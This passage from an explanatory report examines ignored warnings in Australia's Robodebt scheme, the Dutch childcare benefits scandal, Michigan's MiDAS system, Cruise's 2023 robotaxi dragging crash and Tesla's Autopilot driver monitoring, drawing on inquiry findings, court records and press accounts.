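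This was a common situation. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the royal commission on Robodebt, pointed out in The Conversation that averaging doesn't suit people in irregular work or students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. To dispute a debt, people had to find evidence of what they had earned in particular fortnights, sometimes as far back as 2010.

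The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a 2023 statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, whose government set up the commission, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after they were pursued for debts under the scheme.

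### How the legal advice disappeared

Averaging was sometimes lawful, and before Robodebt officials used it occasionally, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that their income had been steady. In June 2014 the compliance branch of the Department of Human Services proposed using it much more widely, citing a section of the Social Security Act to argue that the law allowed this. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the royal commission found that the branch had completely misunderstood the section, which allowed averaging only in specific circumstances.

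The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, asked its own lawyers, who advised in November that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework." In January 2015 Andrew Whitecross, a manager in the department, emailed Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, strongly advising against the proposal. Wilson later agreed that the legal advice he described was "unequivocal".

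Social Services sent its objections to Human Services, where general manager Mark Withnell passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD." His staff drafted a reply, but they and Withnell later accepted that it did not sensibly answer the legal point. Human Services then removed the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from its draft brief to the minister, as well as the reference to the need for new legislation. After Social Services repeated its advice, the final brief told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the proposal needed legislation, but did not make it obvious that averaging was the reason.

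A month after Morrison signed that brief, the paper for Cabinet's budget committee no longer mentioned the legal problem. The royal commission thought Morrison should have asked why. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed, because ministers relied on the heads of departments to certify that such problems had been resolved. It added that if Morrison had asked, Social Services would probably have told him that it now better understood how the scheme complied with the law.

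This is a good defense of Morrison, but it makes the departments look worse, because even a minister who asked the right question would probably have received a confident but wrong answer. The two Social Services officers whom Withnell misled had since come to accept averaging, so their department had in a sense withdrawn its objection. But it did so without new legal advice, and Human Services had never obtained any. The anti-corruption commission thought competent independent advice would very likely have stopped the scheme, at least until Parliament changed the law.

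### Savings promised before the test

The government budgeted for Robodebt to save A$4.77 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22. The royal commission found that these savings were a fundamental reason for including the scheme in the 2015–16 budget, although officials had barely developed it and some of its designers did not think it was ready. Human Services officials described pressure to get the measure through. The commission considered the timetable too short for such a large and complicated scheme, though it acknowledged that tight timetables were normal for budget measures.

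Lawyers found a problem early, and Human Services also had a clear sign before the scheme started that averaging usually gave the wrong amount. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts its officers had worked out by hand, and just over 95% were different. Some of the differences may have been small, so this does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

In May and June 2015 the department ran a pilot with 2,600 people. About 60% did not respond to its attempts to contact them, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. This mattered because the department planned to use averaging for people who did not respond. Staff drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, but according to an email that November, Withnell had decided not to send it to her. The royal commission suggested that Campbell had either heard the results in person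 and preferred not to have them in writing, or had not heard them because her staff were afraid to give her bad news.

By the end of 2016, the government had promised further welfare savings in an election campaign and was counting on them to help balance the budget. Robodebt saved an estimated A$406 million, about 9% of the original target. Running it and winding it down cost A$971 million, so the government lost about A$565 million on the scheme.

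### The objections of front-line staff

In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, told her supervisor, an internal help desk, and her director she was concerned that the new process did not collect enough information to calculate debts properly. The department was still running a manual version of the scheme, and it launched the automated version that July.

On January 25, 2017, after weeks of bad publicity, Campbell assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor wrote to her the same day about the problems. The royal commission found that Campbell's statement was false and that she failed to engage with Taylor's concerns.

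Taylor's warning is particularly useful evidence because Taylor handled the cases and the warning reached the head of the department while the scheme could still have been stopped. The royal commission noted that the staff who testified may not have been typical. However, their union also raised concerns with ministers and executives from early 2017 and received little meaningful response.

Human Services defended its results by saying that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics said this meant an error rate of 20%. Both sides were too generous to the scheme, because the system could use averaging to produce a debt when a recipient did not reply. The 80% included people like the one in the example above, who owed nothing.

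### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, began examining Robodebt. This should have revealed the 2014 legal advice. But Wilson left it out of her department's first reply, and a later reply claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme in response to the concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission, in its findings on Wilson, described this as an intentional attempt to mislead the Ombudsman.

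Social Services asked Anne Pulford, one of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice, for another opinion, and she now wrote that the government could use averaging as a last resort. The royal commission found that this advice was wrong, that Pulford most likely knew it, and that an official had pressured her. Lawyers at Human Services were also looking for a justification. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer there, testified that he had raised concerns in 2017, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the department's legal advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get".

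The Ombudsman concluded in April that Robodebt was operating lawfully. That finding relied heavily on a letter of assurance from Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, who did not know about the 2014 advice and had not asked whether there was any. For the next two years both departments cited the finding as evidence that the scheme was legal, although it was based largely on their own assurances.

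### Tribunal rulings that stayed private

On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data alone could not prove that a person owed a debt. He ordered Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records.

The department's lawyers found no error in the ruling, and the department did not appeal. It applied the decision to the person who brought the case and kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients could not learn about Carney's reasoning. The department did not tell other tribunal members about the ruling either.

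There were some arguments for not appealing. The ruling did not bind other members, some of whom had accepted averaging, and the department said it wanted to spare recipients the burden of an appeal. But after a similar ruling in 2018, one of its lawyers noted that an appeal would bring the question of legality into the open. The royal commission concluded that the department had accepted such rulings only as far as was convenient. By not appealing, the department avoided the risk that a higher court would rule against the whole scheme.

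### Two more years of warnings

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department paid the bill but never asked the firm to finalize the advice. Allyson Essex, the manager who had requested it, agreed that staff should prepare a briefing for the minister, but none reached him. The royal commission thought she may have put off dealing with the advice because she knew it would cause problems for Campbell, who by then ran the department.

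Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government lawyers advised that Masterton had good prospects of winning. Human Services then took five months to ask for an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. The opinion arrived on September 24, but Renée Leon, the new head of Human Services, did not give it to the minister, Stuart Robert, until October 29. The government announced three weeks later that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone.

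Leon testified that Robert responded to the opinion by saying, "Legal advice is just advice." Robert did not remember the conversation. The royal commission thought his memory was probably at fault but attached no significance to the remark. Robert ordered an end to averaging within two weeks. The long delays in seeking the advice and passing it on probably did more harm than anything he said when he received it.

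### Findings, replies and compensation

The royal commission and the anti-corruption commission agree that officials handled the scheme extremely badly, but they disagree about several people's intentions. The royal commission found that Withnell set out to mislead Cabinet, and that Campbell knew the Cabinet paper was misleading and kept quiet. In 2026 the anti-corruption commission was not satisfied that Withnell had meant to mislead Cabinet as well as the other department, and it cleared Campbell, Morrison and two others of corruption. Its definition of corruption required dishonesty or abuse of office, so those it cleared could still have done their jobs badly. According to Information Age, 16 people were also referred to the Australian Public Service Commission.

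Campbell told the royal commission that her failure to correct the Cabinet paper was an "oversight". Morrison (2026) wrote in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the new findings cleared him of misleading Cabinet and showed that his evidence about a longstanding practice of averaging was not untrue. The anti-corruption commission heard that officers had long used averaging, but only as a last resort after looking for other evidence, a step that Robodebt skipped.

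Other ministers said they were defending government policy. Alan Tudge, who was responsible for Human Services during the criticism of early 2017, believed he had to carry out Cabinet's decision. The royal commission accepted that he made some improvements, including a manual check before the system used averaging, but found that he never questioned averaging itself. Robert said Cabinet solidarity had obliged him to defend the scheme in public. The commission found that solidarity did not require him to cite statistics he knew could not be right.

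The New Daily (2023) reports that the victims reached a settlement worth A$1.2 billion with the government in 2020. Most of this was refunds and canceled debts, and only about A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025, after the royal commission exposed what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

The legal objection of 2014–15 comes closer to meeting all five tests of an overridden warning than anything in the Boeing or Uber records. Officials named the problem before launch, senior managers received the warning, and the unlawful method they had been warned about caused the harm. Both inquiries identified pressure as a cause. The royal commission emphasized the demand for savings, while the anti-corruption commission emphasized the timetable and a senior manager's demands on her staff. That manager, Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary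 at Human Services, died before either inquiry began and could not reply. Some of the scheme's designers also sincerely misunderstood the law, so pressure was not the only cause.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. If a parent had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs or lacked a document, officials often demanded back the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

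The policy had broad political support. In 2013, news reports revealed that gangs had used Bulgarian citizens to claim Dutch benefits fraudulently. Members of parliament demanded tougher controls, and the government set up a ministerial committee on fraud. The government also expected the recovered money to cover the cost of extra enforcement. The parliamentary inquiry's *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) criticized the government, as well as parliament for passing such harsh laws and the courts for upholding them.

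In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote a memo about several hundred parents who had used one childminding agency. She concluded that the office had acted reprehensibly toward them and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow her advice, and she told the inquiry that they had stopped involving her in the case. Parliament did not see the memo until October 2020, three months before the government resigned over the scandal.

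The Dutch tax authority argued that the law required it to demand full repayment, and until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court agreed. This is a stronger defense than Human Services had in Australia, where tribunals were already ruling against averaging in 2017. But it doesn't fully answer Palmen, whose memo also criticized how the office had treated the parents.

Palmen's memo was a specific warning that reached people who could have acted, but it came after the office had stopped many of the parents' benefits. Ignoring it prolonged the harm and delayed compensation. It is unclear why her managers ignored it. They were under political pressure to fight fraud, but they may have been more worried about admitting liability. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims.

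The case Palmen examined began with a fraud team's investigation of a childminding agency, not with a risk score, and her memo was not about an algorithm. The tax authority separately used a risk-scoring model, which learned from past cases to pick out benefit applications for officials to check by hand. Its factors included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. The model helped decide whom officials investigated, but the consequences were so severe because of the all-or-nothing repayment rule.

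### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which could accuse people of fraud and penalize them without human review. It sometimes made the same mistake as Robodebt, spreading a person's earnings evenly over a quarter and treating the mismatch with their weekly reports as evidence of fraud. It then sent the person questions, often through an online account they no longer checked, and could treat silence as an admission. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest.

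The agency later reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided alone and found that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud. That error rate is far too high to justify as a side effect of catching fraud. The agency overturned a smaller share of the cases in which staff had been involved.

The agency cut about a third of its staff around the time of the launch, while the fund that received the penalties grew from a few million dollars to more than $60 million. The state therefore had a financial reason to keep the system going, but this does not prove that anyone allowed false accusations to continue for the money. The agency stopped fully automated fraud decisions in 2015 and refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action, after arguing for years that the claimants had sued too late and that it owed no damages.

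MiDAS is a weak example of an overridden warning because the best-known audits and lawsuits do not identify anyone who specifically warned about its fraud decisions before the launch. It fails the first of the five questions for that period. Claimants and their lawyers complained once the accusations began, so the agency could have stopped sooner, but that differs from launching despite a warning. The agency's managers may simply have replaced experienced staff with a system that nobody had tested properly.

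### How political pressure differs from commercial pressure

A company that cancels a product loses future sales, but a government that cancels a savings measure may have to find the money elsewhere, because it has already used the expected savings to offset other spending. Robodebt's savings were in the budget before the pilot had tested any of the assumptions behind them, so officials who later questioned income averaging were also questioning part of the budget.

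Ministers also make commitments in public and to each other. Tudge thought a Cabinet decision bound him, whereas Boeing's chief executive could have ordered a second sensor for MCAS without asking the rest of the industry. Tudge could still have taken his doubts to his colleagues, as the royal commission pointed out, but he would have had to admit that the critics he had dismissed were right.

Another difference is that the hazard in Australia was a legal one. An engineer can't change the physics behind an unwelcome test result, but officials who disliked the 2014 advice could ask for another opinion, leave advice in draft, or keep it from the department that needed it. Companies also look for legal advice that suits them, but a welfare agency's power to demand money depends entirely on the law. Legal advice was therefore the scheme's main safeguard, and officials treated it as negotiable.

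Finally, welfare agencies may not notice their mistakes because wrongful debts look like savings. The failure was obvious when Uber's car hit Elaine Herzberg, but when Robodebt billed someone who owed nothing, the department recorded a debt to recover. The recipient bore the cost, as other people do in the earlier calculation of when a firm profits from ignoring a risk. Recipients also couldn't switch to another welfare agency.

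The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that budget proposals state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the question. It also recommended that departments document the assumptions behind the savings they promise from measures like Robodebt. The anti-corruption commission reported that the government had implemented the rules on legal advice by February 2026. If these rules had applied in March 2015, the 2014 advice should have reached Cabinet, provided that Social Services had disclosed it.

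## Cruise's October 2023 crash in a company-commissioned report

The fullest account of a 2023 robotaxi crash in San Francisco comes from a law firm hired by Cruise, which ran the robotaxi and was about 80% owned by General Motors. The Robodebt inquiries, by contrast, could compel officials to testify. The lawyers Cruise hired mainly examined what its staff told regulators after the crash. Evidence about earlier safety warnings comes mostly from former employees, leaked documents and city officials.

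### The crash

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman stepped into a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi, then stopped in the next lane because of oncoming traffic. A Nissan driven by a human hit her there at 21.7 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Immediate braking would have avoided the collision, but the software took about half a second to send the braking command. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel, and stopped.

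The software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. After a frontal collision like this one, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed put, but it was programmed to pull out of the traffic lane after a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, it moved off with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, until a wheel spinning against her body triggered a fault response. Without that response, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

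The car had contacted Cruise's remote operators in Arizona, but it was already pulling over when they connected, within five seconds of the impact. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not recognize that a person was trapped.

### The Quinn Emanuel and Exponent reports

Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that Cruise paid the law firm Quinn Emanuel for its review. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. Cruise published the report in January 2024 and said the lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a basic misunderstanding of what the company owed the government and the public.

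More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on October 3. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The Quinn Emanuel report quotes an employee who wrote afterwards that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask".

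The lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. This is weaker than finding that nobody intended to mislead them, and it does not cover what Cruise told the press. Cruise's leaders decided not to tell journalists about the dragging, and the company kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even when senior communications staff knew this was wrong.

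The evidence also had gaps. Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators, and two remote operators had lost their jobs by the time it tried to reach them. Another operator, who was on duty that night, said nobody at Cruise had ever asked about the crash (Mathews, 2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup*).

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent attributed the dragging to the side-impact error. It also found a mapping error that kept the car from registering that it was already in the outermost lane. It identified no hardware or software failure, which suggests that the problem was the design. Exponent conceded that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. This concession is credible because Cruise was paying the firm.

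Neither firm assessed Cruise's safety engineering. Koopman (2024) points out in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that they therefore didn't review the company's risk analysis or its backlog of unresolved hazards. Cruise may have considered the danger of a car moving with someone under it and accepted the risk, or nobody there may have thought of it. The two reports don't establish which, so they can't show whether Cruise put expansion ahead of a warning.

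### Expansion targets and the August 2023 permit

There is good evidence that Cruise was in a hurry. It was publicly aiming for $1 billion in revenue by 2025. A former insider told Mathews that the company also had an internal goal of $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023, and that its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". Vogt declined to comment.

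To take in $150 million a year at a hypothetical $15 a ride, Cruise would have needed to give about 27,000 rides a day. It had 70 robotaxis on San Francisco's roads at the end of 2022. Even if it had used all 950 vehicles that it recalled after the crash, each would have needed to give almost 30 rides a day. By October 2023 Cruise was also offering limited service in Phoenix, Austin, Houston, Dallas and Miami, and preparing to operate in Nashville, Japan and Dubai.

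Competition with Waymo also created pressure. Insiders quoted in The New York Times' *G.M.'s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023) blamed a tech-industry culture, led by Vogt, that put speed before safety. According to the excerpt in Off the Kuff's *Another look at Cruise*, Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft. One of Mathews's sources described an "undertone" at Cruise that General Motors was watching and that Waymo was better.

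In December 2022 Cruise (2022) asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services, to let it expand its driverless service. San Francisco officials objected that robotaxis were blocking traffic and hindering emergency crews. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) urged the commission to approve the Cruise and Waymo applications "without further delay". After a contentious hearing in August 2023, the commission approved both.

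A week later, a Cruise robotaxi failed to yield to a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, and the two collided. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Cruise to halve its fleet, but Cruise kept planning launches in new cities.

The city's objections therefore reached a regulator that could have acted on them and did not. But Cruise was running driverless cars in San Francisco before the August decision, so a refusal might not have kept the car in the October crash off the road.

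### Internal warnings

In May 2022, someone claiming to work for Cruise told the Public Utilities Commission in a letter that employees "generally do not believe we are ready to launch to the public" and were afraid to admit it. The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems* reports that the letter arrived nearly two weeks before the commission first allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides. The Wall Street Journal could not verify that the writer was an employee, according to Smart Cities Dive.

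According to InsideEVs, Cruise replied that in a survey of about 2,000 employees, 94% agreed that safety was a top priority for the company. This is consistent with the letter, because employees can believe that their company values safety and still think that its product isn't ready. If they were afraid to say so, a company survey would be unlikely to reveal their doubts.

"These vehicles were not ready. And we would say as much," a former employee told Mathews. That person recalled cars freezing in intersections and failing to detect objects close to the ground. Another said the cars sometimes did not stop quickly enough at stop signs. But a third said Cruise had tested the cars thoroughly before the 2022 launch, and that it reduced or stopped the fleet afterwards over even small problems. All three spoke after the crash, when hindsight could have affected their memories.

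Internal documents are better evidence. In November 2023 The Intercept reported that Cruise's internal materials showed the company knew its cars had trouble driving safely around children and could not detect large holes in the road. In one test, a car detected a child-sized dummy but still hit it at 28 mph, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. The Intercept's story appeared a day before Cruise announced its recall, according to SFist's *Cruise Recalling Self-Driving Robotaxis Nationwide Amidst Report Vehicles Had Safety Issues* (2023).

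None of these internal warnings concerned the behavior that caused the dragging. The closest was the complaint about low objects, because the robotaxi's own body partly blocked its sensors' view of the woman. But staff were worried about cars running over something small, and were not discussing what a car should do after hitting someone.

### External warnings

The city's complaints may have contributed to the hazard. Koopman suggests that Cruise might have programmed its cars to pull over immediately because of public criticism that they blocked traffic. The published parts of the company's reports don't confirm this. They say only that the maneuver was meant to achieve a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

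If Koopman is right, Cruise created a danger partly by responding to complaints. Some of these were about safety, since a stalled robotaxi can delay a fire engine. Moving the car quickly out of the way prevents that delay, but is safe only if the car has detected that nobody is underneath it.

Koopman's stronger argument is that Cruise removed safety drivers too early, for business and publicity reasons, and that earlier incidents were ample warning. A safety driver could probably have prevented the dragging, even if nobody had foreseen this particular failure. Similarly, the fleet cut that Robbie Miller proposed before the Tempe crash could probably have prevented it, even if nobody had foreseen how it would happen.

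Other outside experts also thought Cruise was moving too fast. Missy Cummings, a professor who runs a robotics center, told NPR that when people discussed who would have the worst accident, "everyone knew it was going to be Cruise." George Mason University (2024), her employer, republished the quote in January, after the crash. The quote is weak evidence of a warning unless someone recorded the prediction before the crash.

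### Cruise's defense and the decision to keep driving

Cruise argued that the Nissan's driver had caused the crash, and that no one could reasonably have expected a car to predict it. After DMV officials asked whether the robotaxi should have anticipated the first collision, a Cruise lawyer agreed with a colleague who called such questions "insane hypotheticals".

Vogt described the crash as an "extremely rare event" and pointed to Cruise's overall safety record. He often told employees how many people died because of drunk drivers. Cruise also said that self-driving cars could eventually prevent many of the more than 40,000 road deaths in the US each year.

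According to the Quinn Emanuel report, this was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. That is encouraging but weak evidence about the true risk, because one injury in five million miles is statistically compatible with a long-run rate anywhere between one per 900,000 miles and one per 200 million. Cruise's cars also had human help, with Michigan Public (2023) citing a New York Times report that remote workers had to intervene every 2.5 to five miles. And a good average would not excuse the dragging, because Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have avoided it.

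On October 3, members of Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether the company should ground the fleet. Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer, said the data did not justify it. The robotaxis kept operating for three more weeks, until the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

Vogt had a point, because such a rare crash was unlikely to happen again within a few weeks. But Cruise could have considered a less drastic precaution, such as keeping every car still after a collision until a remote operator had checked it. This would have blocked some lanes, but that is much less harmful than dragging another person. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the pull-over response.

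### Penalties and General Motors' withdrawal

The DMV said that Cruise's cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then took its whole US fleet off the road, Vogt resigned, and the company cut about 900 jobs.

The later fines were for what Cruise had told regulators and not for how its car had driven:

- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal car safety regulator $1.5 million. NHTSA's *Consent Order* says that Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports.
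- In November 2024 it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, under a deal with federal prosecutors that lets them revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms within three years.
- In California, where it faced a possible $1.5 million fine, Cruise first offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). It later proposed $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission.

These add up to about $2.1 million, much less than the $8–12 million that Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman. The consent order did not close NHTSA's separate investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians.

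Cruise's agreement with prosecutors is in tension with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The charge was about the written report, whereas Quinn Emanuel's finding relied heavily on staff's attempts to show the video in meetings. Cruise had also sent NHTSA the full video before filing the first report, which makes it less likely that the company meant to hide the dragging. A company may accept such a deal to avoid a trial, so it is not proof of a deliberate plan. Still, the admission is a good reason not to treat the conclusion of the company's own lawyers as final.

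Cruise's new managers said they were in no rush to return to the road, according to The Star's *The very slow restart of GM's Cruise driverless car business* (2024). In December 2024 General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, announced it would stop funding robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. If haste contributed to the crash, it cost the company far more than the fines.

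### Applying the five questions

| Warning | Hazard named? | Reached someone able to act? | Not acted on? | Pressure the reason? | Hazard caused the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous letter, 2022 | Stranded cars; otherwise general | Yes, the state regulator | The regulator still issued the permit | Not shown | No |
| Internal documents on children and holes | Yes | Probably | Partly; Cruise kept its cars on the road | Plausible | No |
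| San Francisco's objections, 2023 | Yes, blocked roads | Yes, the state regulator | Yes, at the August vote | Not shown | No, though they may have influenced the design |
| Question about grounding the fleet, October 3 | Yes | Yes, Vogt and West | Yes | Plausible; the stated reason was the safety data | It already had |

The clearest override of a safety warning came after the crash, when Vogt and West decided to keep the fleet running even though they knew exactly what the car had done. No second dragging is known to have followed, and the public would probably never have heard of the decision if the first had not made it newsworthy.

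Cruise's hazard records from before October 2023 would be the best evidence of whether safety warnings were overridden before the crash. Someone at the company had decided that a car could move by itself after a side impact. The danger was easy to see once people thought about it. In a meeting with NHTSA the morning after the crash, someone remarked that the last thing you would want to do with a pedestrian under the car is move. Attendees disagree about whether the regulator or Cruise's own engineer said this.

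## Tesla's Autopilot in court records and insider accounts

Cruise's robotaxis operated without a human driver, whereas Tesla's Autopilot relies on the driver to notice when it is about to make a mistake. Cruise's hazard records have not become public, but crash victims have sued Tesla, and a court can order a company to hand over documents and its engineers to testify.

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes it as combining cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), which can steer on city streets. Despite the name, the driver has to supervise FSD and remains responsible.

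Engineers reportedly objected to how Tesla's cars check that the driver is watching the road and to the company's removal of radar.

### Eye tracking and the steering wheel

Autopilot originally monitored drivers with a sensor that measured small turning forces on the steering wheel. If the driver applied none for a while, the car gave visual and then audible warnings. The sensor could detect a hand moving the wheel but not where the driver was looking, so a driver could avoid the warnings while reading a phone.

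In May 2018 The Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla's engineers had wanted better driver monitoring. Some developers had worried since 2015 that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Didn't Add Eye-Tracking And Steering Wheel Sensors To Autopilot Over Cost*. Newser reports that engineers discussed using a camera and infrared sensor to track the driver's eyes and a steering-wheel sensor to detect hands. They raised these ideas before Autopilot went on sale and again after a Florida man died using it in 2016.

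Tesla executives, including chief executive Elon Musk, reportedly rejected extra Autopilot safety features as too expensive, ineffective and annoying to drivers (Thubron, *Tesla refutes reports it rejected extra autopilot safety features over costs*). One unnamed source told The Wall Street Journal, "It came down to cost, and Elon was confident we wouldn't need it." Musk replied on Twitter that Tesla had rejected eye tracking "for being ineffective, not for cost", according to Tesla Motors Club (2018).

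Musk therefore confirmed that Tesla had considered and rejected eye tracking, and disputed only why. His reason was plausible at the time. SlashGear's *Smarter Autopilot Attention Tracking Reportedly Vetoed By Tesla Execs* reports that only one car on the market in 2018, a Cadillac, used eye tracking, and Green Car Reports notes that many other carmakers used steering-wheel sensors like Tesla's. But the Cadillac showed that the technology was good enough to sell, and Tesla could have used an imperfect eye tracker alongside its wheel sensor.

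In 2021 Tesla began using a camera inside the car to look for inattentive drivers. By then it evidently thought watching the driver's face was worthwhile, though the technology may have improved.

The NTSB, which later investigated the Tempe crash, gave Tesla a better-documented warning in September 2017. After investigating the Florida death, it recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers find a more effective way to sense whether drivers were paying attention. The other five replied, but Tesla had not formally responded by October 2021, when the NTSB's chair complained about it in a letter to Musk. The NTSB can't compel a carmaker to act, so Tesla faced no penalty for not responding.

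### The federal investigation and the recall

NHTSA, unlike the NTSB, can order recalls. It opened an investigation in August 2021, prompted by Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles while using Autopilot. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had analyzed 956 crashes. It set aside 489, mostly because the data were inadequate, another driver was at fault, or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

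| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for instance on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car drifted off the road | 111 |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes killed a total of 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports, for 109 frontal crashes, how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. In 59 of them it was at least five seconds, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 480 feet. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

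The drivers in these crashes had satisfied Tesla's attention checks, so the checks could work as designed and still miss a driver who wasn't watching the road. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks with a system that encouraged drivers to leave the driving to the car. For example, Autosteer switched off when the driver adjusted the steering, while the rival systems NHTSA tested paused and then resumed.

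The agency did not calculate how often cars using Autopilot crash. Tesla learned of crashes mainly when an airbag or similar device went off, and sometimes not even then. The 211 frontal crashes are good evidence of how Autopilot fails, but they can't show whether it makes driving more dangerous overall.

NHTSA began discussing its concerns with Tesla in October 2023, and on December 12 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars for a software update. The update added more checks on drivers and could suspend Autosteer for those who failed them, according to Teslarati. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99% of the cars had the update.

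But on the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and notes that part of the update was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

Two more recent reports suggest that the problem continues. On October 13, 2026, a Tesla entered a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal crashes in federal filings, but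 redactions limit what the public can learn about them.

### Tesla's safety statistics

In his 2018 reply about eye tracking, Musk also said Teslas were the safest cars on the road. The company now says FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers.

Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* found that Tesla had compared crashes that set off airbags in its own cars with a federal crash rate that included much milder crashes. NHTSA's Autopilot analysis found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. If the federal rate covered all such crashes, this mismatch alone would make identical cars look about 5.6 times safer. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American car, which is much older than the average Tesla and lacks newer safety features. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters considered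 it misleading marketing.

Even a fair comparison would measure the software together with the person supervising it, who prevents some of its crashes. These criticisms don't show that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving, but they mean Tesla can't use its figures to rebut a specific complaint about inattentive drivers.

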